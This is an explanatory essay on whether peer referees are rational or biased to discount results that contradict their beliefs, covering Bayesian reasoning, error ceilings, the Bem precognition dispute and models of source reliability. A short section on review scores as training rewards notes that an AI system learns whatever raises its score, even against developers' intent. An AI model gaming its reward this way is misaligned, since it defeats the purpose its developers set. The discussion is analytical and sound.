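# Is it rational or biased for a referee to discount results that contradict the referee's beliefs?

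## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Journals and conferences usually ask a few specialists, called referees, to judge a study before accepting it. This process is called peer review. Anyone who knows a subject well enough to judge a study will also have an opinion about what it should have found, and referees tend to give lower ratings to studies whose results contradict their opinion. Psychologists have documented this tendency since the 1970s, but there is no agreement on whether it is a fault. It may be a bias that protects mistaken beliefs, or it may be good sense, because surprising results are more often wrong.

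Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested how referees respond to results that contradict their beliefs. The referees were behaviourists, psychologists who use rewards to change behaviour. The manuscript they reviewed described an invented experiment on whether giving children toys for solving puzzles reduces their interest in puzzles once the toys stop. Behaviourists mostly denied that it does. One referee received a version in which the rewarded children stayed interested, and called it "an excellent paper". Another received a version with the same introduction and procedure, but with two of the curves swapped so that the rewards seemed to do harm. That referee's review began, "There are so many problems with this paper". On average, the referees who saw the unwelcome results also rated the procedure lower.

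Mahoney argued that referees should have rated the procedure the same, because it had not changed. If the question matters and the method is adequate, he said, the scientific community should want to know the answer, whatever it is. He also said that referees had the logic backwards. A failed prediction can refute a theory, but a successful one cannot prove it, since some other theory might have predicted the same thing. On that view, the manuscript with the unwelcome result was the more informative of the two.

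The defence is that a failed prediction refutes a theory only if the experiment worked as described, so a referee with good grounds for the theory has good grounds for asking first whether the experiment did work. In the same way, someone whose bathroom scale shows ten kilos less than it did yesterday is right to suspect the scale. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, a review of the psychology of biased judgment, accepts that two people can weigh the evidence without bias and still reach different conclusions, because they started from different beliefs or because they demand different amounts of proof. MacCoun also points out that a disagreement between two judges does not show which of them is wrong. In Mahoney's case, the admiring referee may have been too easy on the paper.

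In this report, a result is contrary if it contradicts what the referee believed before reading the study. A referee discounts a contrary result by giving the study less weight or a lower rating because of that contradiction. The dispute is about whether discounting is justified, and the answer depends a good deal on what the referee is rating.

### Three questions inside one score

A referee reads the manuscript, writes comments for the author and the editor, fills in some ratings and recommends a decision. Mahoney's referees rated the relevance of the topic, the methodology, the presentation of the data, the discussion and the overall scientific contribution, and then chose a recommendation between "accept" and "reject". Current forms are similar. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, instructs referees to consider whether a submission is technically sound and its claims well supported,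 and also sets a bar for significance and originality. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has its referees rate soundness, significance and novelty separately and justify each rating. The editor still needs a yes or a no at the end, and the separate ratings tend to merge into one overall judgment.

That judgment mixes three questions: whether the conclusion is true, whether the study was well made, and whether the journal should publish it. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. A careful study can reach a false conclusion because its sample happened to be unusual, and a sloppy one can be right by luck. A journal may have good reason to reject a careful study with a true conclusion if everybody already knew the answer, and to publish one whose conclusion is probably false if other people need to see it before they can check it.

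Part of the confusion is that peer review has several purposes. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) lists the official one, ensuring quality and rigour, along with improving how scientists design and communicate their research. It adds that peer review also filters research, directing attention towards promising questions and interesting results. Referees have to look at a paper's result to do this filtering, but arguably should need to look at it little, if at all, to check the paper's rigour.

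Mahoney's form had no box for whether the referee believed the finding, and boxes for soundness, significance or novelty don't quite record that either. A referee who thinks the conclusion is false therefore has to express this somewhere else, and the mark for method is an obvious place. The editor will read a low mark for method as information about the study, and has no way of telling when it reflects the referee's opinion of the hypothesis instead.

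So how does the defence of discounting fare on each question?

The rule is a good guide to truth, because what a referee already knows about a subject is relevant to whether a new claim about it is correct. MacCoun accepts that this leaves "an open door to personal bias", since the rule doesn't prevent a person from starting with a silly belief. On this account, the conclusion is still defensible if the person estimates the strength of the evidence soundly and combines it coherently with the starting belief. But philosophers and statisticians still argue about whether personal starting beliefs have any place in scientific inference.

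Whether a study was well made depends on both its design and how it was carried out. The design, as the manuscript describes it, is equally good or bad whatever the result. Three groups of children and a follow-up after six weeks are no better or worse a design if two of the curves are swapped. But the referee can't see mistakes in carrying out the study that the manuscript leaves out, such as a mislabelled data file or a camera that nobody switched on. An odd result can be a clue to such mistakes, just as an odd weight can be a clue that the scale is faulty. The defence therefore has some force here, though how much depends on how often studies go wrong and what the faulty ones tend to find. It doesn't support a referee who calls the design poor because the result was unwelcome.

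Publication brings in the costs of error. A referee may think a claim 70% likely to be true and still have to say yes or no, which requires a threshold. MacCoun gives the standard formula from decision theory for where to put it:

$$p^* = \frac{u(FP)}{u(FN) + u(FP)}$$

Here $u(FP)$ is how much one minds accepting a false claim, $u(FN)$ is how much one minds rejecting a true one, and $p^*$ is the probability above which one should accept. An editor who minds the two errors equally has a threshold of one half and accepts the 70% claim. An editor who considers a false acceptance four times as bad has a threshold of 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, and rejects it, even though the two editors agree about the evidence. MacCoun says that a difference in standards can excuse different verdicts, but not different readings of how strongly the same data support the claim.

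A journal or conference can publish a study without declaring it true, so the formula does not settle whether to publish it. If a contrary result might be right, checking it could teach a field much more than a tenth confirmation of what it already believes, which is a reason to publish the study even when the referee doubts it. NeurIPS makes some room for such studies by listing negative results as a type of contribution, although it warns that the bar for significance and originality is high. A referee can consistently think a result is probably wrong, find no fault in the method, and recommend publication, but a single score cannot express all three judgments.

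### Prior, Bayes factor and posterior

Working out how large the discount should be takes some arithmetic, and the usual example is a medical test. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test for it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 1% of people who don't. If someone with no symptoms tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

The probability of disease before the test is the prior. It is easiest to handle as odds, meaning the chance that something is true set against the chance that it is false, and here the odds are 1 to 999. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive test is 90% probable with the disease and 1% probable without it, so the Bayes factor is 90. The probability after seeing the evidence is the posterior, and in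 odds it takes a single multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

That gives 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%, so the person is probably healthy. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of those test positive, while about 100 of the 9,990 healthy people test positive. Most positive results come from healthy people because there are so many more of them.

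The positive test was still substantial evidence, since it raised the probability of disease from 0.1% to 8%. If a second test is also positive, and its errors are independent of the first one's, it multiplies the odds by 90 again, to about 8 to 1 in favour of disease, or 89%. But if something harmless in this person's blood triggers the test every time, a repeat will be positive whether or not the disease is present, and it adds very little evidence.

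If a patient whose symptoms already made the disease an even bet gets the same test result, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the Bayes factor is still 90, and the posterior probability is about 99%. Two doctors who each had one of these patients would be right to reach opposite conclusions from the same result. Two referees can be in the same position when they judge a hypothesis from a study. A behaviourist and a critic of behaviourism may agree exactly on how strong the study is, both adjust their beliefs in the direction it supports, and still disagree widely. The behaviourist is obliged to adjust by the right amount, but does not have to end up convinced.

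A referee's prior is less secure than the doctor's, which came from counting cases. It comes from reading, experience and the opinions of colleagues, and some of that may itself be the product of earlier discounting. In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) raises a related problem about authors. He imagines two scientists who have each spent years publishing support for rival theories, and asks whether a result that favours one theory should count for more if it comes from the scientist who supported the other. The question is whether a study's Bayes factor can depend on who ran it as well as on the numbers.

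The example also shows that doubting a result is different from doubting the quality of the test. The healthy person's positive result was probably a false alarm, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer made a bad test. The error rates were known from the start, and the low posterior came from the rarity of the disease. If the doctor were unsure whether this particular kit worked, a run of positives from people without symptoms would be a good reason to have it checked, because a broken kit would explain them better than an outbreak would. A referee is nearly always unsure in this way, because studies don't come with known error rates.

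### Review scores as a reward for AI research

A reward signal is the score that developers train an AI system to increase. The system makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The system learns to produce whatever raises the score, which may not be what the developers intended. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often work out the score by comparing an answer with the known one, running tests on code or checking a proof line by line. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of reward is hard to apply to open-ended work such as judging and proposing research ideas, where no answer key exists. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly concludes that once a claim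 is novel or a matter of interpretation, the available check is often a learned score or another model's assessment. Referees' scores are expert judgments of open-ended work, and science already produces them in large numbers, so developers have an obvious reason to try using them as rewards.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, describe CycleResearcher, in which one model writes papers and is rewarded by a second model trained to imitate human referees' scores. Tong and colleagues instead used a reward model trained on citations, which reflect the wider community's judgment. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, used both sources, along with synthetic examples, to train a model that scores research ideas before anyone has carried them out. They warn that relying on any single signal of quality can introduce systematic bias.

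Xin and colleagues collected verdicts from referees who had read whole papers, including the results, but their scoring model is given only the idea (the question, the motivation, the proposed method and the plan for testing it). If a referee marked a paper down because of its findings, the model could learn that the question was not worth asking. Overall, the verdicts are a reasonable stand-in for judgments of the ideas alone. In a check of 200 cases, people judging only the ideas agreed with the paper-level verdict on the best idea 84.5% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether unwelcome findings account for any of the remaining cases.

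High agreement with human referees would not remove the worry either. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an AI referee that follows the NeurIPS guidelines and scores AI-written papers. When tested against real conference decisions, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers) of 69%, against 66% for humans. Because this test measures agreement with human committees, an AI referee that had learned to discount contrary results as the committees did would score higher than one that had not.

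## How far a contrary result should change a referee's belief

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life has to compare the chance that it happened with the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken. Witnesses lie and make mistakes fairly often, so a false report is nearly always more likely than a miracle.

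Hume's comparison is the odds calculation in words. One side is the probability that the miracle happened and the witness reported it, and the other is the probability that nothing happened and the witness reported it anyway. If $H$ is the miracle and $T$ is the testimony, the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(T \mid H)}{P(T \mid \text{not }H)}$$

which is the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. Hume's rule is to believe the report when the ratio is greater than 1.

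The same calculation gives the size of a referee's discount. Suppose four referees with different priors read a study that supports a hypothesis with a Bayes factor of 20, which is fairly strong for a single experiment.

| Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The last referee multiplies the odds by 20 like the other three, and still ends up 98% sure that the hypothesis is false.

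In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) gave a much more extreme example. For illustration, they set the prior probability of precognition, the supposed ability to perceive future events, at $10^{-20}$. They then imagined a flawless experiment whose result was 19 times more probable if precognition exists than if it doesn't. The posterior is about $19 \times 10^{-20}$, or one chance in five billion billion.

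By this arithmetic, though, sixteen such experiments would multiply the odds by $19^{16}$, which is nearly $3 \times 10^{20}$, and make precognition more likely than not. Hardly any sceptic would accept that conclusion after sixteen modest psychology experiments, and with good reason, because real experiments are not flawless.

### Why one study's force has a ceiling

The bottom half of a Bayes factor is the probability of getting the result if the hypothesis is false. Researchers usually calculate it as though chance were the only thing that could produce a false result. But a mislabelled file could also do it, as could a faulty procedure, selective reporting or fraud. Let $e$ be the probability that, if the hypothesis is false, something of this kind produces such a result anyway. The bottom half is then at least $e$. The top half is a probability, so it can't be more than 1, and therefore

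$$\text{Bayes factor} \le \frac{1}{e}$$

If $e$ is 1%, no single study can have a Bayes factor above 100. A smaller p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if chance alone were at work) doesn't help much, because it shrinks only the part of the Bayes factor's denominator that comes from chance. The maximum Bayes factor is about 17 when chance would produce the result one time in 20, 91 at one time in 1,000, and 100 at one time in a trillion.

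In O. J. Simpson's murder trial, a DNA expert put the frequency of one bloodstain's profile at between 1 in 57 billion and 1 in 150 billion people, and the defence alleged that the police had planted some of the blood. Koehler's 1996 law-review article, *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, pointed out that a juror who thinks there is a 20% chance of planting would expect a match at least 20% of the time even if Simpson had never been near the scene. For that juror, the match can't favour his presence by more than 5 to 1, though it can still be overwhelming evidence that the blood was his. A referee similarly has to distinguish whether chance produced the data from whether the theory is true.

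It is easy to overestimate $e$ by counting every study with a fault, because most faults don't produce the particular result in question. If one study in ten has a serious fault, and a fifth of those faults would create a strong effect in the reported direction, $e$ is 2% and the ceiling is 50. A careful researcher can lower $e$, for example by publishing the plan of analysis in advance or inviting a sceptic to help run the experiment. The same ceiling applies to results the referee likes.

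When the prior is lower than $e$, impressive data mostly persuade the reader that something went wrong. *A Skeptical Eye on Psi* (Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2016) quotes the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued that if deception starts out more probable than extrasensory perception, sensational data only strengthen the case for deception. Jaynes used "deception" for everything from slips in record-keeping to deliberate falsification. Suppose a reader gives telepathy a prior of one in a million and thinks that error or fraud would produce a sensational result one time in a hundred. However extreme the data are, the reader should still think error or fraud is 10,000 times more likely than telepathy.

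Replication raises the ceiling if the errors are independent, as with the repeated medical test. Two such studies with error rates of 1% each have a joint ceiling of 10,000. If both teams used the same faulty software, and the fault produces the result every time, the ceiling is still 100. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed such shared failures in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They found that even a low rate of shared failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that extra agreement can lower confidence.

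A small example shows how that last finding can be true, even though it sounds wrong. Suppose ten teams test a hypothesis. Each team gets a positive result 60% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. There is also a 1% chance that all ten share a flaw that makes every result positive. If eight of the ten results are positive, the flaw can't be present, and the Bayes factor in favor of the hypothesis is in the tens of millions. If all ten are positive, it is only 1.6. Even if the hypothesis is true, ten teams without the flaw would all get positive results so rarely that the flaw is the more likely explanation. Real flaws don't affect results this uniformly, so eight positive results out of ten would not rule them out as clearly.

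### The dispute over Bem's experiments

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition, with more than 1,000 participants, in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field. In the first, 100 people guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or right of a screen. For erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of about 0.01. Bem reported statistically significant support for precognition in eight of the nine experiments.

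Wagenmakers and colleagues gave two reasons for assigning precognition a very low prior. Nobody has proposed a mechanism by which a future event could affect the brain, and there is no sign of precognition in ordinary life, where it would be extremely profitable. They calculated that a gambler with a 53.1% success rate on red or black at roulette, who started with 100 euros and bet 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million euros before going broke, yet casinos still make money.

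They also objected to how Bem had tested the idea. The first experiment included erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones showed an effect. If each of the five kinds has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the five are independent, the chance of at least one is about 23%. The Bayes factor for the finding that some kind of picture worked could then be at most about 4. Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, replied that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set, which the critics had not acknowledged.

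The main argument was over the Bayes factors. When Wagenmakers and colleagues recalculated Bem's ten main tests, only one gave what they classed as substantial evidence for precognition, with a Bayes factor of about 6. Three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six hardly favoured either side. The calculation didn't use their prior of $10^{-20}$, so it seemed that a neutral reader would get the same result.

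Bem and colleagues disagreed, because the calculation needs a second assumption, which is easy to confuse with the first. The first is the prior on psi (the umbrella term for telepathy, precognition and the like), which is the probability that it exists. The second is how large the effect would be if it did exist. This second assumption goes into the Bayes factor itself, because "psi exists" doesn't predict any particular hit rate without an assumption about how strong psi is likely to be.

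Suppose people make 1,000 guesses and get 531 right. This is about seven times more probable if their true success rate is 53% than if they are guessing at random. But it is about 2,500 times *less* probable if their true rate is 60%. The same data support a theory of weak precognition and count heavily against a theory of strong precognition. A Bayes factor for "precognition exists" averages over all the strengths that precognition might have, so it depends on how much weight each strength receives:

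$$P(\text{data} \mid H) = \int P(\text{data} \mid \delta)\, p(\delta \mid H)\, d\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the effect, measured in standard deviations, and $p(\delta \mid H)$ is the weight on each size.

Wagenmakers and colleagues had used a standard default that spreads probability over a wide range of effect sizes. Bem and colleagues pointed out that it put a probability of 0.57 on effects of 0.8 or more, and 0.06 on effects larger than 10. Typical effects in psychology are between 0.2 and 0.3, and Bem's averaged 0.22. If psi were as strong as the default allowed, its existence would not be in dispute. Bem and colleagues instead assumed that any real effect had a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.5. Under this assumption, the Bayes factor for the first experiment rose from 1.64 to 4.94, and for the ninth from 5.88 to 10.12. Multiplying the factors for all nine experiments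 gave 0.632 under the default, slightly against psi, and 13,669 under theirs.

Changing one technical assumption shifted the combined result by a factor of about 20,000. Bem and colleagues calculated that, in a version of the test that counted only effects in the predicted direction, a reader would need a prior probability that psi exists of one in 100 million or lower to remain about 95% sure that it doesn't.

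Bem and colleagues were right about the default. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, a later methods paper, also lists the failure to build prior knowledge into these assumptions among the problems that the dispute exposed. But the figure of 13,669 is unreliable too. Borsboom and colleagues, who include Wagenmakers, replied that multiplying the nine factors was a serious statistical error. The first experiment provides information about the size of the effect, so the assumed sizes should change before anyone analyses the second. This objection also applies to the 0.632, which Bem and colleagues got by the same multiplication and which counts the same unrealistic guess about the size of the effect against psi nine times. Borsboom and colleagues added that the individual results were unimpressive even under an assumption that came close to making the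 evidence for psi as strong as possible. The journal had closed the discussion by then. According to Wagenmakers' blog post *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, on Bayesian Spectacles, the group wrote a further rebuttal but never submitted it for publication.

Neither side's calculation included $e$, which matters more than the assumption about effect sizes. If there was even a 1% chance that something other than psi or luck would produce a set of results like Bem's, the Bayes factor for the whole set is at most 100. A reader with a prior of one in a million should then put the probability of psi at no more than one in 10,000, whichever effect sizes are right.

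The ceiling is also a problem for the sceptics. Wagenmakers and colleagues said that evidence could overcome their prior, since a version of Bem's first experiment with about 2,000 participants would give a Bayes factor of around $10^{24}$. They said the experimenters would have to plan everything in advance and take the utmost care. But a Bayes factor that large requires a chance of error below $10^{-24}$, and no laboratory is nearly that reliable. In practice, no single experiment could persuade someone who held a prior of $10^{-20}$.

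### Parapsychology as a control group

Several later experiments failed to reproduce the effect, though they were large enough to have a good chance of detecting it. In 2014 Bem and three co-authors responded with a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories, which gave a Bayes factor in the billions. They argued that this should reduce odds of $10^{20}$ to 1 against psi to $10^{11}$ to 1.

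In Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that if the 90 experiments should have that effect, a second batch like them should bring the odds against psi down to about 100 to 1, and a third should make psi practically certain. Yet everyone already expects the next batch to look like the last one, whether the cause is psi or poor technique, so its results can't help anyone choose between the two explanations. Alexander also thought Wagenmakers was far too confident, and asked whether Wagenmakers would still attribute the results to coincidence if God certified every study as perfect.

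Alexander's main argument is that parapsychology serves as a placebo group for the rest of science, a comparison he credits to Allan Crossman. A drug trial includes a placebo group because some patients would recover anyway. Parapsychology, he says, similarly shows how often science produces positive results when there is nothing to find, because its researchers sincerely study something that doesn't exist. They follow the usual rules and get positive results about as easily as other scientists do, which suggests that those rules let through a great many false positives.

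The argument assumes that psi doesn't exist, so it can't show that psi doesn't exist. But for anyone who accepts the assumption, it gives a rough estimate of $e$, which is uncomfortably high. It also suggests that some of the faults are ones nobody has thought of. Alexander describes a joint experiment by Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in psi, and Richard Wiseman, who didn't. They tested whether people can sense someone staring at them over a video link, and both used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure. Only Schlitz's sessions showed an effect. If psi didn't cause the difference, the cause was something that two careful people, each watching for the other's mistakes, had failed to find.

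A referee can't apply this high estimate of the false positive rate only to parapsychologists. If ordinary methods often produce false positives, the ceiling on the Bayes factor is low for ordinary findings as well, including those that support the referee's own theory. But a finding with a prior of 30% doesn't need a large Bayes factor to become probable.

Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, objects to holding psi to a higher standard. He notes that Wiseman has said remote viewing (a form of clairvoyance) is proven by the standards of any other area of science, but that the paranormal needs higher standards. Williams replies that nobody has defined how high those standards should be, or what makes a claim extraordinary. Physicists discuss parallel universes without facing the same demand. If the standard is vague, critics can raise it whenever somebody meets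 it.

His best example is a series of telepathy experiments. In 1986 the sceptic Ray Hyman and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton agreed on a procedure meant to avoid the flaws Hyman had found in earlier studies. Participants tried to identify which of four targets another person was concentrating on, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A 1994 meta-analysis of experiments that followed the procedure found a success rate of about 32%. A later meta-analysis by sceptics, covering 30 newer studies, found no significant effect. Parapsychologists then reported that adding ten more studies made the effect significant again. Hyman eventually questioned whether statistical results alone could establish that a phenomenon exists.

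The Bayesian answer to Williams is that the same standard applies to everybody. Psi needs more evidence than an ordinary claim because its prior probability is lower, just as the patient without symptoms needs a second positive test. That deals with the complaint that equally strong evidence leads to unequal belief, but it doesn't excuse Hyman. Agreeing on a procedure was a chance to say in advance how low $e$ would be if people followed it, and how much a positive result would then count. A sceptic who chooses a value for $e$ only after seeing the result can always choose one high enough to explain the result away.

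Williams also argues that priors can protect a whole way of thinking from contrary evidence. If a scientist's prior on psi comes from a general conviction that every valid theory must fit classical physics, it may be so low that no data could ever confirm psi. We can use the ceiling to tell when a prior is this low. With a prior of one in 1,000 and an $e$ of 1%, one study can raise the probability to about 9%, and a second with independent faults can raise it to about 91%. With a prior of $10^{-20}$, it would take more than ten perfect studies, no two of which could share a fault, to make psi more likely than not, so a scientist with that prior has in effect stopped looking at evidence.

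### Whether a referee who knows better may ignore the study

Saul Kripke devised an argument that it is sometimes reasonable to ignore contrary evidence. Suppose a referee *knows* that nobody can perceive the future. A study that seems to show otherwise is evidence for something false, so it must be misleading, and the referee may ignore misleading evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows anything may ignore all the evidence against it. Gilbert Harman published this puzzle about dogmatism, with a reply, in his 1973 book *Thought*.

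Harman's reply is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The referee was entitled to call the study misleading only while knowing that precognition is impossible, and after reading a strong enough study, the referee may no longer know that. Roy Sorensen argued that a person can know the sentence "if there is evidence against this, it is misleading" before any such evidence appears, but only because they expect none. Once the evidence arrives, they lose their reason for believing the sentence and can't use it to dismiss the evidence. Other philosophers have allowed that the referee may still know that precognition is impossible after reading the study, but have criticised the habit of ignoring evidence against whatever one thinks one knows. People with that habit will also ignore evidence in the many cases where they are wrong.

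For a Bayesian, the puzzle arises only for someone who is completely certain, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended never giving a claim a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example, which Borsboom and colleagues repeat, was that we should give a small probability to the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change our belief.

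A referee is often right to think that a contrary result is probably misleading, but should still become less sure of the theory because of it. A referee who is 99.9% sure of a theory and reads three contrary studies, each with a Bayes factor of 20 against the theory and no faults in common, should be 98% sure after the first, 71% after the second and 11% after the third. The referee would have been right to think the first study was probably wrong, but someone who dismissed each study for that reason would still be 99.9% sure after all three.

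### From belief to a decision

The calculation so far gives a probability, and an editor needs a verdict. MacCoun's threshold $p^*$ connects the two. Put in terms of odds, it tells the editor to accept when the posterior odds are greater than $u(FP)/u(FN)$, the aversion to a false acceptance divided by the aversion to a false rejection. This makes it possible to work out how strong a study would have to be:

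$$\text{Bayes factor needed} = \text{prior odds against} \times \frac{u(FP)}{u(FN)}$$

If the odds against a hypothesis are 100 to 1 and an editor thinks wrongly accepting it is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the editor should ask for a Bayes factor above 400. If $e$ is 1%, no single study can provide that, so the editor should ask for an independent replication instead of a smaller p-value. At the same odds, an editor who thinks wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is ten times as bad as wrongly accepting it needs only a factor above 10.

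Williams complains that sceptics hardly ever consider the consequences of wrongly rejecting psi. Those consequences are a reason to act on a lower probability, for example by funding more experiments, but not to think psi more likely. People may also be bad at stating how probable something must be before they act on it. MacCoun reports that researchers predict mock jurors' verdicts better from how much the jurors say they mind each kind of error than from the level of proof they say they require, though even the best of these predictions are fairly poor.

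Under MacCoun's restriction, an editor who dreads publishing nonsense may set a threshold of 400 for the Bayes factor, but may not judge a study's Bayes factor to be 2 when it is 20. However, as the Bem dispute shows, two people can honestly calculate different Bayes factors from the same data if they assume different effect sizes or different chances of error. Each side can state and defend these assumptions about the world, as Bem and colleagues did with the figures on typical effects in psychology, but the assumptions should not depend on how much anyone would mind being wrong.

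## How far a contrary result should lower the rating of the study

A referee doesn't know a study's error rate and has to guess how likely the study is to have gone wrong, and the study's result can be a reason to change that guess. Referees can therefore argue that a contrary result is a reason to rate the study itself lower, even if they would have praised the same method had it produced a different result. This is a stronger defence than arguing that the result had a low prior probability.

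Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), worked out how this inference should go. Their model is of scientific instruments of uncertain quality, but it also fits studies. It drastically simplifies by assuming that a study is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and gives a report that has no connection with the truth. An unreliable study has a fixed probability $a$ of reporting that the hypothesis is true, whether or not it is. The referee doesn't know which kind of study this one is.

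Let $h$ be the prior probability of the hypothesis and $r$ the reliability of the study, meaning the probability, before anyone sees the result, that it is a reliable one. A "yes" can come from a reliable study of a true hypothesis, which has probability $rh$, or from an unreliable study that happened to say "yes", which has probability $(1-r)a$. The reliability after a "yes" is the share that comes from reliable studies:

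$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{rh}{rh + (1-r)a}$$

Suppose a referee gives a hypothesis a 5% chance of being true, thinks 80% of studies like this one are reliable, and expects unreliable ones to say "yes" half the time. Out of 1,000 such studies, the referee should expect these numbers:

| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable study says "yes" | 40 | 0 |
| Unreliable study says "yes" | 5 | 95 |
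| Reliable study says "no" | 0 | 760 |
| Unreliable study says "no" | 5 | 95 |

Of the 140 studies with a "yes" result, only 40 are reliable, so a contrary result lowers the probability that a study is reliable from 80% to 29%. Of the 860 with a "no" result, 760 are reliable, so the expected result raises it to 88%. The method is the same in both cases, but on these numbers the result makes a large difference to the probability that the procedure was carried out properly, whereas Mahoney thought that swapping two curves should make no difference to how referees rate the procedure.

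In the same table, the hypothesis is true in 45 of the 140 cases where the study's result is "yes", so its probability rises from 5% to 32%. The referee should think that the study is probably unreliable and also that the hypothesis is about six times as likely as before.

Under this model, the referee must also raise the rating of a study whose result agrees with the referee's beliefs. Before seeing the result, the referee gives a 14% chance to the rating falling to 29% and an 86% chance to it rising to 88%, which averages to the original 80%. A referee who marks down contrary studies but never marks up agreeable ones can't appeal to this argument.

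The formula assumes that whether the hypothesis is true does not affect whether the researchers did good work. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) considers this reasonable for most subjects, but mentions as an exception the hypothesis that people suffer from confirmation bias, which, if true, would make the people reporting on it less reliable.

### What the size of the drop depends on

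Rearranging the formula shows that reliability falls whenever $h$ is smaller than $a$, and rises whenever $h$ is larger, whatever the value of $r$. In other words, a study loses credit if the referee thought its result less likely to be true than a worthless study would be to report it. So the referee needs some idea of what worthless studies tend to report. With the same 5% prior and 80% reliability, the answers vary widely:

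| Chance that an unreliable study says "yes" | Reliability after "yes" | Belief in the hypothesis after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 29% | 32% |
| 100% | 17% | 21% |

The 1% case can arise when an experiment depends on a very delicate measurement, so that almost any mistake would hide the effect. A positive result is then a sign that the researchers did the work properly, and a referee who doubted the hypothesis should rate the study *higher* for having found it. At the other extreme, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS) describes a model by Claveau in which an unreliable source says "yes" no matter what, as an author determined to report a success might.

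Careful researchers sometimes draw an unusual sample, so even a reliable study can be wrong. The simplified version ignores this, but Bovens and Hartmann's full model allows for it, because the instrument reports on a testable consequence of the hypothesis, which may hold even when the hypothesis is false. Suppose a well-run study finds an effect 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. With the other numbers unchanged, a contrary result now lowers the probability that the study is reliable to 41% instead of 29%, because bad luck could also explain the result. Belief in the hypothesis rises only to 22%. A referee who blames every surprising result on bad work will therefore be too hard on the researchers, even if the referee is right about the hypothesis.

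The philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Angere developed a model in which a source can have any probability of being right, from 100% down to zero, instead of being either perfect or useless. The recipient spreads their belief over that whole range. A source that is right half the time is guessing, and one that is right less often than that is "anti-reliable", meaning that what it says is evidence for the opposite. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), which Olsson co-wrote, gives the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another.

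The two models can lead to the same belief in the hypothesis but different ratings of the study. In the example above, a study has a 90% chance of giving the right answer (80% from reliable studies and 10% from lucky guesses by unreliable ones). If a referee using Olsson's model also starts with an average of 90%, a contrary result raises belief in the hypothesis to 32%, as before. But how far the study's rating falls depends on how much the referee thinks reliability varies between studies. If the referee thinks studies are either perfect or useless, the chance that this one gives right answers drops from 90% to 64%. If the referee thinks most studies in the field are spread smoothly between 75% and 100%, it drops only to about 85%. A referee who was certain that the figure was exactly 90% shouldn't lower it at all, for the same reason that a false alarm doesn't discredit a medical test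 with known error rates.

So how far a referee can justifiably lower a study's rating depends on how unsure they were about its quality before seeing the result. A referee who knows the laboratory and its procedures well has less reason to lower it a lot.

It is harder to defend a referee who treats a source as anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than right. Suppose a referee thinks a rival laboratory is right only 30% of the time. When that laboratory reports support for a hypothesis with a prior of 5%, the referee's belief in the hypothesis should fall to about 2%. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a person's starting beliefs can decide whether a report counts for a claim or against it. A laboratory would deserve this treatment only if it got things backwards quite consistently, and good evidence of that must be rare. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a positive report can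 leave belief in a hypothesis unchanged but can't lower it, which seems a more sensible limit for peer review.

### Counting the same surprise twice

A referee who has lowered a study's reliability to 29% may feel that there is one more step to take. The study now looks poor, and poor studies deserve little weight, so the referee gives it the weight of a study with a reliability of 29%. The formula for belief in the hypothesis is

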